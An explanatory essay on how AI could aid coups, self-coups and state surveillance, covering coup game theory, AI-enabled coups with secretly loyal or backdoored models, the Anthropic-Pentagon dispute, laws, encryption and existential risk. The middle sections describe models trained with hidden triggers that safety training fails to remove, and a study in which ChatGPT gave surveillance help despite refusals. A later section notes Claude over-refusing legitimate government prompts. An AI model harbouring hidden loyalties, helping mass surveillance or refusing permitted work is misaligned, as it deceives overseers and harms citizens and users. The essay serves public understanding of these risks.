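Suppose that two of a country's ten garrison commanders start a coup, and each of the other eight must decide whether to join. Joining a coup that wins brings a promotion, worth 2 points. Joining one that fails means prison or a firing squad, worth −10. A commander who stays loyal loses his post if the coup wins (−2) and keeps it if the coup fails (0). If he thinks the coup will win with probability *p*, he joins when

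2*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > −2*p*,

which means when *p* is above 10/14, or about 71%. His opinion of the president appears nowhere in the sum. If all eight commanders give the coup a 60% chance, they stay in their barracks and the two plotters go to prison. If all eight give it an 80% chance, they join and it wins.

The plotters therefore have to change what officers expect. A review of Singh's book in Australian Outlook describes how they bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already defected, which Singh calls "making a fact". This is why plotters seize the radio station. Davidson describes another tactic from the book, in which plotters gather the top commanders in one room and announce that everyone there has agreed to the coup. Each commander then sees that nobody objects.

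AI can now imitate a general's voice, so a plotter could make this announcement to each commander by phone. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 30% chance that most of the army has joined, and then gets a call in the chief of staff's voice saying that it has. If he thinks such a call is 90% likely when the claim is true and only 5% likely when it is false, his estimate rises to 89% and he joins. But if he knows that plotters can fake the call, and puts the chance of getting one when the claim is false at 45%, his estimate rises only to 46% and he does not join. The forgery therefore works best while officers think it is difficult. Once they know it is easy, plotters need evidence that is harder to fake, such as tanks outside the ministry.

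Doubt about whether video is real can also hurt a government trying to stop a coup. In July 2016, plotters in Turkey took over the state broadcaster and made a presenter read their statement. President Erdoğan then appeared on a private channel by video call from a mobile phone and asked people to take to the streets. The coup had failed by morning. A president in the same position today would have to convince viewers that the call was real.

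Governments gain more from AI before the coup begins, while the plotters are still recruiting. As an invented example, suppose the plotters must approach five officers, and each conversation carries a 5% risk that the government finds out. They would have a 77% chance of getting through all five undetected. If software that reads officers' messages and compares their movements raised the risk per conversation to 30%, that chance would fall to 17%. Even on the day of the coup, a government that spots the two rebel units early can call the other eight commanders before the broadcast and tell each of them, truthfully, that the other seven are still in barracks.

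Present-day AI probably helps incumbents more than plotters, because monitoring a few hundred officers costs little. The exception is a plot led by the security chief who runs the monitoring.

Singh's theory has critics. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that in one of the book's cases, mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters, which suggests that loyalty mattered more than messaging. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, argues that a country where bloodless coups are normal needs a different analysis from one like Chile, where Pinochet's coup broke with a democratic tradition. Some officers would refuse to join a coup no matter how likely it was to succeed, so a forged phone call would not recruit them.

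### Staff who cannot refuse

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wrote *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* for Windows on Theory in a personal capacity. Barak argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed a large bureaucracy and have struggled to keep it obedient. The KGB, for example, went through several purges meant to ensure its officers' loyalty. AIs that replaced these officials would obey whoever controlled their training or instructions, and would not leak documents or refuse illegal orders. Barak thinks a government could do this without robots or genius-level models, because it already has a monopoly on force.

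Barak gives the example of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, and thinks current models can already do much of its work, or nearly can. If AI replaced its staff, the agency's leaders could investigate their political enemies on a large scale. A human auditor who reads the news may realise that everyone on this month's list belongs to the opposition. Even a model that would refuse to take part in persecution might not recognise it, because it handles each taxpayer's file with no memory of the others.

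Today's models refuse some orders, but the Iranian and Chinese cases described earlier show that users can often get around a refusal. A human official who refuses an order remembers it and may tell a judge or a newspaper about it.

Automation would not remove everyone who might object. People would still have to write the instructions that pick out the government's enemies, maintain the system and handle appeals. An agency that replaced 10,000 auditors with software and 100 engineers would have far fewer potential whistleblowers, but each engineer would know more about the scheme than an ordinary auditor did. The software could also keep a record of every instruction, which would help investigators if the government let them see it.

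American agencies have begun to replace staff with software for reasons unrelated to coups. In April 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, announced plans to automate a million work hours a year, according to TRANSCEND (2026). That is the work of about 500 full-time employees. The GSA had already cut nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture said that staff cuts had made it "untenable" to have a person check what the AI does (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Well before anyone gives an improper order, governments may therefore have lost some of the people who could refuse it.

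### The mechanisms of an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. It focuses on AI that is loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

Davidson told Filan that AI openly loyal to one leader could be enough by itself for that leader to seize power. In Davidson's scenario, tension with China leads the United States to rush AI into its armed forces, and the president insists that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, as drones always have. Opponents object that this would make a coup possible, but the president has a record of punishing people who resist and gets his way. He then ignores one legal limit after another and uses the robots to clear protesters from the streets. The plan requires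 no brilliant strategy. Davidson believes that such an army would violate the intention of the US Constitution but isn't confident that the text would make the army illegal.

This requires one person to command enough machines capable of replacing soldiers and police officers. Davidson suggests that 10% of the machines might be enough if the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Present-day AI cannot replace infantry, though it can do a leader's paperwork. Even semi-autonomous police robots are at an early stage of development, according to an article in Lawfare. Davidson also describes the robot army as the extreme case at the end of a long process of automation.

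Hidden loyalties would be more useful to someone without public authority, such as the head of an AI company, than to a president, who can simply demand that the government's systems obey him. The plotter would need access to a model's training, a way to give the model a loyalty that testers could not find, and armies and ministries that used the model. The first two already exist in crude form. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour.

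A trigger of that sort is much simpler than a secret loyalty. To help with a coup, a model would have to recognise the right moment without an obvious signal, work out what would help the person it served, and keep its purpose secret through months of ordinary work. It would also need control of something important. A secretly loyal system that drafts letters for a defence ministry could leak or delay them, but it couldn't move a battalion. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup, and gives two reasons that still hold in 2026: soldiers have to operate the weapons, and several companies supply them.

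A group with exclusive access to an AI would use it to plan its moves, win arguments and find weaknesses. This requires an AI that is good at political strategy and much more capable than everyone else's. In 2025, Davidson was surprised by how persuasive AI had become, and cited an experiment in which AI posts on Reddit's r/changemyview forum did better than nearly all human ones. But Davidson expected AI to improve at strategic planning later than at coding and mathematics, because developers can automatically check whether a program runs but not whether a plan would win over a parliament.

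Exclusive access also looks less threatening if AI stops improving. Companies sell very capable models to anyone who can pay, including opposition parties, courts and newspapers. If capability stayed where it is, open-weight developers would have time to catch up with any models that remained private. A government could still ban or block the services to deny its opponents access, but one able to do that already has a good deal of power. Davidson thinks it is much less clear that exclusive access would be enough to seize power without loyal AI throughout the government. It might be enough, for example, if a superintelligent system designed new weapons and automated factories built them.

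In an interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that if AI never improved beyond its current level, "I wouldn't be very concerned about extreme power concentration". She would expect a more moderate concentration, within the historical range. Her reason was that anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run a company like Amazon needs many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. Models have become more capable since then, but this is still true.

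She uses "extreme concentration" to mean a tiny group controlling most of what matters in the world, so her answer doesn't rule out a smaller danger. A president who stays in office unlawfully would concentrate power to a degree well within the historical range, and might need much less help from AI.

### A leader who already holds office

In a self-coup, a leader who already holds office seizes unlawful power. The leader can do it in one day, by closing parliament, or over years, by packing the courts and legislature with supporters. Davidson thinks that established democracies are well protected against military coups but less protected against self-coups. In August 2025, Davidson cited Venezuela and Hungary as examples. Venezuela had gone from a long-standing democracy to an authoritarian state by 2020. Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán in April 2026, so a country can still reverse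 a gradual takeover while its elections decide who governs.

The army often decides whether a leader's attempt to seize power succeeds. *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* (Grewal, 2024) lists leaders who used soldiers to shut down parliaments, repress protests or try opponents in military courts, including Alberto Fujimori in Peru in 1992 and Kais Saied in Tunisia in 2021. In Guatemala in 1993, Indonesia in 2001, and both Peru and Brazil in 2022, the army refused and the attempt failed.

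But a leader who takes over gradually may not need soldiers for years. He first needs tax inspectors, prosecutors, election officials and the police to cooperate, or at least to stay out of his way. AI can already help with this, because his staff can lawfully use it on government computers with government data. The debate about this risk is best documented in the United States, where agencies give ordinary administrative reasons for what they are doing and critics worry about what a leader could do with the result.

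### Watching the civil service

Civil servants can frustrate an elected leader by working slowly, leaking or refusing to cooperate. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Maria Nagawa (2026) argues that they can do this because politicians cannot see exactly what officials think or do. States now collect more data on their own employees, and AI can combine records that used to be kept in separate systems. Nagawa concludes that illiberal leaders can now identify and punish officials they consider disloyal on a large scale, and that the laws protecting officials need updating.

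Leakers are much easier to find than opponents in a whole population, because the list of suspects is short. Suppose 50 officials opened a document and one gave it to a journalist. Assume, as before, that the system catches 90% of leakers and wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. When it flags someone, it will be right about two times in three, compared with once in 112 in the search for organisers. An investigator can check the access logs by hand, but AI makes it practical to do this for every leak.

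General disloyalty is harder to detect. An official who delays an order may disagree with it or may have too much to do. A leader who doesn't mind dismissing competent people may not care about the reason. Dismissing a loyal official by mistake can also pass for a routine staff cut, so it is less likely to cause a scandal than a wrongful criminal conviction.

Some recent American measures would produce the kind of data such a system needs. In November 2026, Sam Corcos, who leads the GSA's technology office, ordered more than 200 employees to email a daily summary of their work or face possible "adverse action" (Boggioni, 2026, *DOGE holdover threatens ‘adverse action’ against federal workers in email order*). The stated purpose was to show managers what everyone was working on and what was holding them up. The reported order does not involve AI, and a manager could skim 200 emails in an hour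 or two. But at the token price used earlier, a model could read a 200-token note from each of some two million federal employees every working day for about $10,000 a year.

The government has also asked job applicants how they would advance the president's agenda and policies. It presented the question as part of a return to hiring on merit, while critics called it a loyalty test. FedScoop's *Court blocks OPM ‘loyalty question’ from use in agency job applications* (2026) reports that a federal judge paused use of the question in September 2026.

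Two weeks earlier, the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate applicants probably did not need the stricter checks required for high-risk systems, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Neither development shows that any agency used AI to grade applicants' loyalty, but an agency free to do both could have a model rank every applicant by enthusiasm for the president, and few people outside the hiring office would know.

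### Linked records and bought data

In March 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with one another, to find waste, fraud and abuse. These are real problems, and separate databases make them harder to detect. For example, a person who claims benefits in two states may appear in two systems that nobody compares.

The most thoroughly examined case is that of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, which has since been disbanded. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) gave DOGE access to millions of employee records, which the government said DOGE needed to modernise the agency. In October 2026, Judge Denise Cote ruled that sharing the records was illegal and said the government had given no credible explanation of why modernisation required personal information, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally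 shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). DOGE had first got access more than a year and a half earlier. A court can order officials to stop sharing data and delete their copies, but it cannot easily check that they have found every copy.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, spent 18 months examining DOGE's data practices. Four agencies gave it incomplete information, and the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not engage with it, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026). The auditors could not be sure that the agencies had protected the public's data. Oversight depends on somebody outside an agency knowing what data it holds, and gaps in that knowledge matter more as AI makes linked records more useful.

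Tools under development to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) identify people to deport have recently drawn similar scrutiny (Bernard, 2026, *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*). Finding such people is part of ICE's legal job. But software that can work out where an immigrant lives from scattered records can do the same for a citizen who organises protests, so protection depends on the rules about whom officials may search for.

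Agencies can also buy personal data they don't already have. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone location history from a phone company. In a 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden, the Defense Intelligence Agency said it bought location data from commercial brokers and did not think the ruling applied to those purchases. Windows on Theory describes such purchases as a way for governments to "launder" surveillance. Agencies were already buying this data before language models made it practical to combine it with public posts and government files.

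These cases show that agencies can assemble the data and that courts and auditors may take a long time to find out what happened. None of them shows an official using AI to keep a leader in power.

The AI personas that Ball imagined in protest groups are part of a longer scenario in which a government uses all of this against protesters. Federal agents enter a city run by the opposition or arrive to "observe" polling stations, and residents start to organise. Agencies combine data they have bought with reports from the personas, which the FBI set up on the pretext of monitoring foreign interference. When protesters gather, facial recognition alerts police if certain people cross a police line, and mass arrests follow.

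Ball calls this a near-future hypothetical, but parts of it are already in use. The company Flock runs networks of cameras that track licence plates, and a 404 Media report that Ball cites describes police using them to follow a man across state lines and create a pretext for searching his car. The FBI's personas appear only in the hypothetical.

### Who would make the arrests?

Ball concludes that peaceful protests like those against ICE in Minneapolis would become impossible. Suppressing them would still require many people. If each arrest takes two officers two hours, including the paperwork, arresting 20,000 protesters takes 80,000 hours of police time, or 10,000 officers for a full shift. The government would then need cells for them, prosecutors to charge them and judges willing to hold them. Arresting 200 organisers would take only 100 officers for a shift. AI therefore helps a government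 most if the protest would collapse without those organisers and their arrest doesn't bring more people into the streets.

A leader still needs those officers to obey. Singh observes in Democracy Paradox that the revolutions in Egypt, Tunisia and the Philippines were also coups, in which soldiers refused to fire on the crowds and pushed the leader out. Lawfare warns that automated policing would leave a commander fewer officers to win over. So far, though, AI has replaced more of the work of finding people than of detaining them.

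Davidson is reassured that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and are loyal to the Constitution, and notes that the military resisted when Trump sought its help against protests. But Grewal cautions that although powerful, politicised armies are the most likely to stage coups, weaker and less political ones are more likely to help a president carry out a self-coup, partly because they have learned to obey civilians. Saied had also courted Tunisia's long-neglected army with promotions and a ministerial post. One Tunisian general told Grewal that calling the order to close parliament unconstitutional would itself have been an intervention in politics.

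Soldiers ordered to shoot into a crowd or lock the doors of parliament can see what their leader is doing. An officer ordered to detain one person can see much less of it if the charge appears valid and a computer prepared the file. Like Barak's AI tax auditor, the officer may have no way of knowing how the government chose the name.

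## Can companies, laws or encryption take these tools away?

A government that wants to monitor its citizens with AI needs a capable model, messages it can read and, where courts still restrain it, a legal basis. Developers can refuse to supply the model, engineers can encrypt the messages, and legislators can forbid the monitoring. But developers and legislators can do little to stop a dictator who writes the laws and runs a downloaded model on his own servers, so his citizens depend mostly on encryption.

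### What a chatbot will help with

AI companies train their chatbots to decline some surveillance requests. Hussain (2026) tested this in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* by sending 110 requests to the free public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. The requests covered seven kinds of task based on reported surveillance systems. Half were plain instructions, and half used known techniques for getting around refusals. A human reviewer judged that ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 73 of all 110 (66%).

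| Kind of request | Requests that got substantive help |
|---|---|
| Systems combining several abilities, such as social credit schemes | 11 of 12 |
| Physical infrastructure, such as camera networks | 12 of 15 |
| Profiling, locating or unmasking individuals | 12 of 17 |
| Inferring private traits, such as health or political beliefs | 11 of 16 |
| Writing surveillance software | 11 of 17 |
| Automated monitoring with little human review | 8 of 15 |
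| Disinformation and censorship | 8 of 18 |

The rates apply only to these requests, which Hussain chose to show the range of things ChatGPT might produce. Some could have come from an ordinary customer, such as an airport that wants facial recognition that works across several cameras. The reviewer judged what the answers contained, not whether anyone could build a working system from them. Still, most of the plain requests succeeded, so a police officer would often get help without disguising the purpose.

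Stricter refusals would also block legitimate users. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem.

### After a ban

A company that runs a model on its own servers can close a customer's account, as Anthropic did with the consultant who built Mali's surveillance platform. The customer loses access to the model but keeps all the software the model has already written. Such a platform consists mostly of databases, search screens and connections to the phone networks. It needs a language model only for certain jobs, such as writing a dossier, and its engineers can switch to another model without rebuilding the rest. Mali's intelligence service lost the use of Anthropic's model for programming but kept its platform, which already ran on local models.

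A ban can still hurt the customer later, when the software breaks or a phone company changes the format of its records. The developer can also publish what the customer was doing.

One company's refusal matters less when others sell something similar. Suppose ten companies offer a good enough model, and each has a 90% chance of turning a particular government away. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so the government will probably find a seller.

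A government can use an open-weight model without asking the developer. Before releasing the model, the developer can train it to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the files can retrain it to comply, and the developer may never learn who has done so. Companies that refuse to supply a customer therefore have the most effect when the customer needs the strongest models or would lose months by switching.

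### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, was a customer of this kind. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not safe for either use. The company also believed that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

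These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model once the department had it. The surveillance limit also covered only Americans, and the same policy allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept or be designated a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave departments that relied on them up to six months. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business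 with the company.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The contract allowed use for all lawful purposes and referred to existing laws on surveillance and weapons. After criticism, OpenAI said the department had agreed to add a term barring intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from brokers. As written, the term came close to one of the limits Anthropic had asked for, although its effect depends heavily on what counts as intentional. In a leaked memo written before the addition, Amodei had dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

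The department had designated Anthropic under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Lin found no sign that the company would sabotage its model, and noted that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after declaring it a threat. But she said the department was free to choose another supplier.

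In the Washington case, the appeals court ruled against Anthropic. In April, it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin had found that Anthropic could not change a model already in use, but both findings can be true because Anthropic still trains the next version.

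On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Congress may also step in. In July, a defence spending bill contained language that would stop the department from labelling an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

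By early October, the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. The removal took longer than planned because Claude was built into several systems, according to a Korean account of BBC reporting (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). The technology chief of Palantir, a defence contractor, said Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations, though Palantir has an interest in saying so (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Even if the change was harder than that, the department had Claude during most of the transition and other companies' models afterwards, so Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of certain uses but did not prevent the department from using AI for them.

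### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do. Voters can replace a president or a member of Congress, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. If a company forbids something the law allows, its managers have overruled the legislature. An important supplier could also obstruct a military operation. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had told the department to call it in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. A company that can refuse to help with surveillance could also refuse to help defend an ally its owners dislike.

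One argument for supplier limits is that "lawful" often means whatever the government's own lawyers say it means until a court disagrees. For the personnel records that DOGE obtained, it took a year and a half for a court to disagree. Another argument is that legislators may not have considered what AI can do with data that agencies can legally buy. Suppliers also know more than their customers about how their models fail.

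The argument about elected officials is strong against a supplier that could disable a weapon during a battle, but much weaker against one that states its terms before signing, because the government can buy from someone else. Anthropic's lawyer made this point at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). If the government punishes the company instead of just buying elsewhere, other suppliers will see the consequences of refusing.

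Leaving every decision to elected officials would not help in a self-coup, because an elected official is giving the orders. A company's own limits on use don't help much either if competitors will accept the work. A statute passed before the crisis would bind every supplier and agency, provided the courts could still enforce it.

### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to such a statute. Since February 2025, it has banned several practices that a repressive government might want to use. Authorities may not score people on their social behaviour and then treat them unfairly because of the score. They may not predict from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime, or use biometric data such as a face to infer someone's political opinions or religion. Nobody may build a facial-recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the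 internet.

The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to look for missing people and victims of trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must allow these uses, and police usually need permission beforehand from a judge or an independent authority. The rules are looser for recorded footage, so police may be able to film a march and identify people later if they can connect the search to an offence.

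A government can create the offence it wants to police. In March 2025, Viktor Orbán's majority in the Hungarian parliament passed a law that allowed the police to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Critics said the law violated the AI Act, but Hungary was still able to pass it. More than 100,000 people marched through Budapest that June, and the size of the crowd probably made them safer.

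The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Barez, Friend and colleagues, says this has left the area open to challenge and interpretation. An intelligence service that used a model to read dissidents' messages could claim the exemption, though it would still have to comply with other European and national privacy laws.

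American law leaves a different gap by letting agencies buy personal data from brokers without a warrant. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. In the same month, Congress banned brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but not to US agencies such as the FBI. An agency whose contract permits "all lawful uses" of an AI model can use the model to analyse any data it has lawfully bought.

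Export controls, which are meant to keep equipment away from foreign governments, can work when a company depends on American parts or customers. In February 2024, the United States put Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment, on a trade blacklist because Egypt had used its products for censorship and surveillance. Sandvine promised to leave dozens of undemocratic countries and got off the list that October. But its former customers could buy from other suppliers. Sandvine had already left Pakistan in 2023, and Amnesty International found that Geedge, the Chinese firm whose files later leaked, supplied the replacement.

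Controls on AI chips are even less suited to this purpose. They can slow a country that needs tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model, but reading text messages takes far less hardware. The few hundred secondhand graphics cards needed to write the daily notes described earlier could be smuggled in a van. Controls on models would come too late for the ones anyone can already download.

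### What encryption hides

End-to-end encryption hides the text of a message from the phone company, the company that runs the app and any language model the state might use. A state can still break into phones with spyware, but it has to infect them individually and keep finding new flaws as manufacturers fix old ones. Encryption therefore makes a state that could cheaply read everyone's unencrypted messages go back to choosing its targets.

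Encryption doesn't hide who is talking to whom. The network operator can see when a phone connects to a messaging service and how much data it sends, and phone masts reveal roughly where the phone is. The company behind the app may also know a user's contacts, though some apps keep very little data. When American prosecutors demanded a user's records from Signal in 2021, it could provide only the date the account was created and the last time it connected. Other records can still be enough to put someone on a list. According to Hussain, a US National Security Agency programme called SKYNET used data about 55 million people's communications, but not the content of those communications, to estimate who might be linked to terrorism.

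Police can also read messages on a phone they seize, if they can unlock it or frighten its owner into doing so. In March 2022, officers in Moscow stopped passers-by and demanded to see their messages. Apps that automatically delete old messages limit what police can find, though an empty phone may arouse suspicion.

Encryption also doesn't protect a group from its own members. The operator who targeted Uyghurs in Syria got messages out of WhatsApp groups even though WhatsApp is end-to-end encrypted. Suppose one person in a hundred is an informant, roughly Pei's estimate for China, and that informants join groups at random. A group of ten then has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a group of 100 has about a 63% chance. Political groups face a higher risk because real informants look for them. Large groups have also become more dangerous to their members because an informant's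 employer can now use a language model to read all of a group's messages.

A government can also push people onto an app it controls. In August 2025, Russia began restricting calls on WhatsApp and Telegram. From September, it required new phones to come with Max, a state-backed messenger. Most people in China already used WeChat, which has no end-to-end encryption and whose operator must obey the authorities. People who keep a foreign encrypted app in such a country can lose touch with everyone who doesn't, and having it may make them look suspicious.

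Democratic governments sometimes want to weaken encryption too. Barez and colleagues describe proposals, leaked in 2024, by a group of senior European officials for access to encrypted software and longer retention of communications data. Such access could help police catch murderers, but it could also help a later government find its critics.

### Tools for resisting

Barez and colleagues want AI researchers to work on three kinds of defence. One is to make privacy protections work in large systems. They include differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the results come out almost the same whether or not any one person's record is in the data. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let *M* be the system that analyses them. For every possible set of results *R*,

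P(*M*(*D*) is in *R*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *R*).

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about that person. If ε is 0.1, a result based on their record can multiply the odds that they are an organiser by at most 1.105. Odds of 1 to 9,999 would rise to at most about 1 to 9,048. A single flag from the message filter described earlier multiplied the odds by 90.

Differential privacy adds noise to data to hide individuals, so no secret police force would choose it. It is more useful for ministries and companies that only need statistics. If people's phones add the noise before sending anything, a later government that seizes the database will learn little about any individual. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the noise makes models less accurate and that public agencies almost never turn such protections on by default.

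They also propose better ways to explain a model's decisions, so that a defendant can show a court that a system relied on ethnicity or religion. They warn that an agency acting in bad faith may disclose only the flattering parts of an explanation. The court must also be willing to listen. Better explanations could have helped someone challenge a welfare-fraud score in the Netherlands, but they would do little for a person accused of subversion in Iran.

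Their remaining proposal is to give people tools that don't need the state's permission, such as phone software that scrambles faces in pictures, clothing that confuses cameras, and programs that disguise network traffic. These can stop working whenever the state updates its model. An officer could also easily spot a few people wearing strange patterns, even if the camera could not identify them. And governments can ban such tools, as Hong Kong's government banned masks during the 2019 protests.

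### Giving citizens the same models

Citizens can use language models too, and some may gain more than officials do, because a ministry already has translators, lawyers and programmers, while a small opposition newspaper may have none. A model can help three journalists search a huge leak or translate reports for foreign readers, or help a new party write its policies and answer voters' questions. This matters most in countries that still hold elections the ruler can lose, where a shortage of staff is often a bigger problem for the opposition than danger.

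A dissident in danger gets less out of AI. He could ask a model on his own laptop to remove details about his job and town before he posts. But even if the model has a 99.9% chance of catching every revealing detail in each post, there is a 39% chance that at least one of 500 posts gives something away. The police can store all the posts and wait for one that does. Asking an online chatbot for help creates another record, and Chinese chatbots usually refuse to help organise people inside the country.

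Even if the police and their targets had identical models, the police would have far more data. Mistakes would also be more dangerous for the targets, since a dissident who trusts the wrong person may go to prison for ten years, while a mistaken suspicion may waste only ten minutes of police time.

In Kuran's model, nobody knows how many others would join a protest. Software could in principle solve this problem. An app could collect secret promises to march and reveal them only once 10,000 people had signed up. But people would have to trust whoever ran the app, and the police could fill it with false promises from thousands of AI personas.

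## Would such a regime be an irreversible catastrophe?

A dictator whose subjects cannot take these tools away may use them for life, and his successors may keep using them. That would be a disaster for the people he ruled, but philosophers who study the gravest dangers to humanity reserve the term "existential catastrophe" for disasters from which humanity never recovers.

The idea of an existential catastrophe comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Humanity could therefore suffer an existential catastrophe without dying out. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. A world government that used advanced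 surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt, and then permanently halted progress, would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom described the loss as the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". A lasting tyranny could cause this by blocking new technology, which would leave humanity in permanent stagnation, or by developing advanced technology and using it badly forever. Bostrom suggested in a note that constant surveillance and chemical manipulation of people's brains might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. Present-day AI can provide some of that surveillance but not the chemical manipulation.

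Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, defined an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". It could take the form of an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but can never leave a terrible state. People might fall into one that nobody wants, or choose one by mistake. An AI-backed dictatorship would be what Ord calls an enforced dystopia, which a small group imposes on everyone else.

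### Why the worst tyrannies ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined how a tyranny could become permanent. He focused on totalitarian regimes such as Stalin's, Hitler's and Mao's, which tried to remake human nature as well as hold on to power. None stayed totalitarian for very long, and Caplan asked whether such regimes are inherently short-lived or the world was just lucky.

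Caplan thinks the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended mostly by luck. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Hitler's generals had favoured a less aggressive policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while they were starving millions of people. Reform began when conditions were comparatively good, so it came from a change of leaders rather than from economic failure. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin had and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers work largely for themselves. Gorbachev lost control of his moderate reforms, and the Soviet Union broke up six years after he took office.

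Caplan argues that successors softened largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were the most likely to travel abroad and see this. A regime can shut out the world, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, and raise a few generations of leaders who know little about it. But then it cannot borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that other countries can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian state that ruled the whole world would escape this dilemma, because its leaders would have nothing to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan named two dangers in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, a short summary of the chapter: any technology that helps solve the problem of succession, and any movement towards world government.

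China's later history complicates this argument, because the Communist Party survived Deng's reforms and still governs, but became much less deadly. A regime can therefore outlast all its opponents and still end its worst abuses. Caplan also notes that ordinary authoritarian governments face a much milder form of the dilemma, since many provide reasonable prosperity and have less to hide from their own officials. Most governments now using AI for repression are of this kind.

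### Six premises

The argument that AI could make a regime irreversible needs all of the following to be true:

1. The regime can stop its people from removing it, by revolt or at an election.
2. It can stop its own generals, ministers and police chiefs from removing it.
3. Every successor will want to preserve it.
4. No foreign power will defeat it or win over its elite.
5. It will never make a mistake, or suffer a decline, that it cannot survive.
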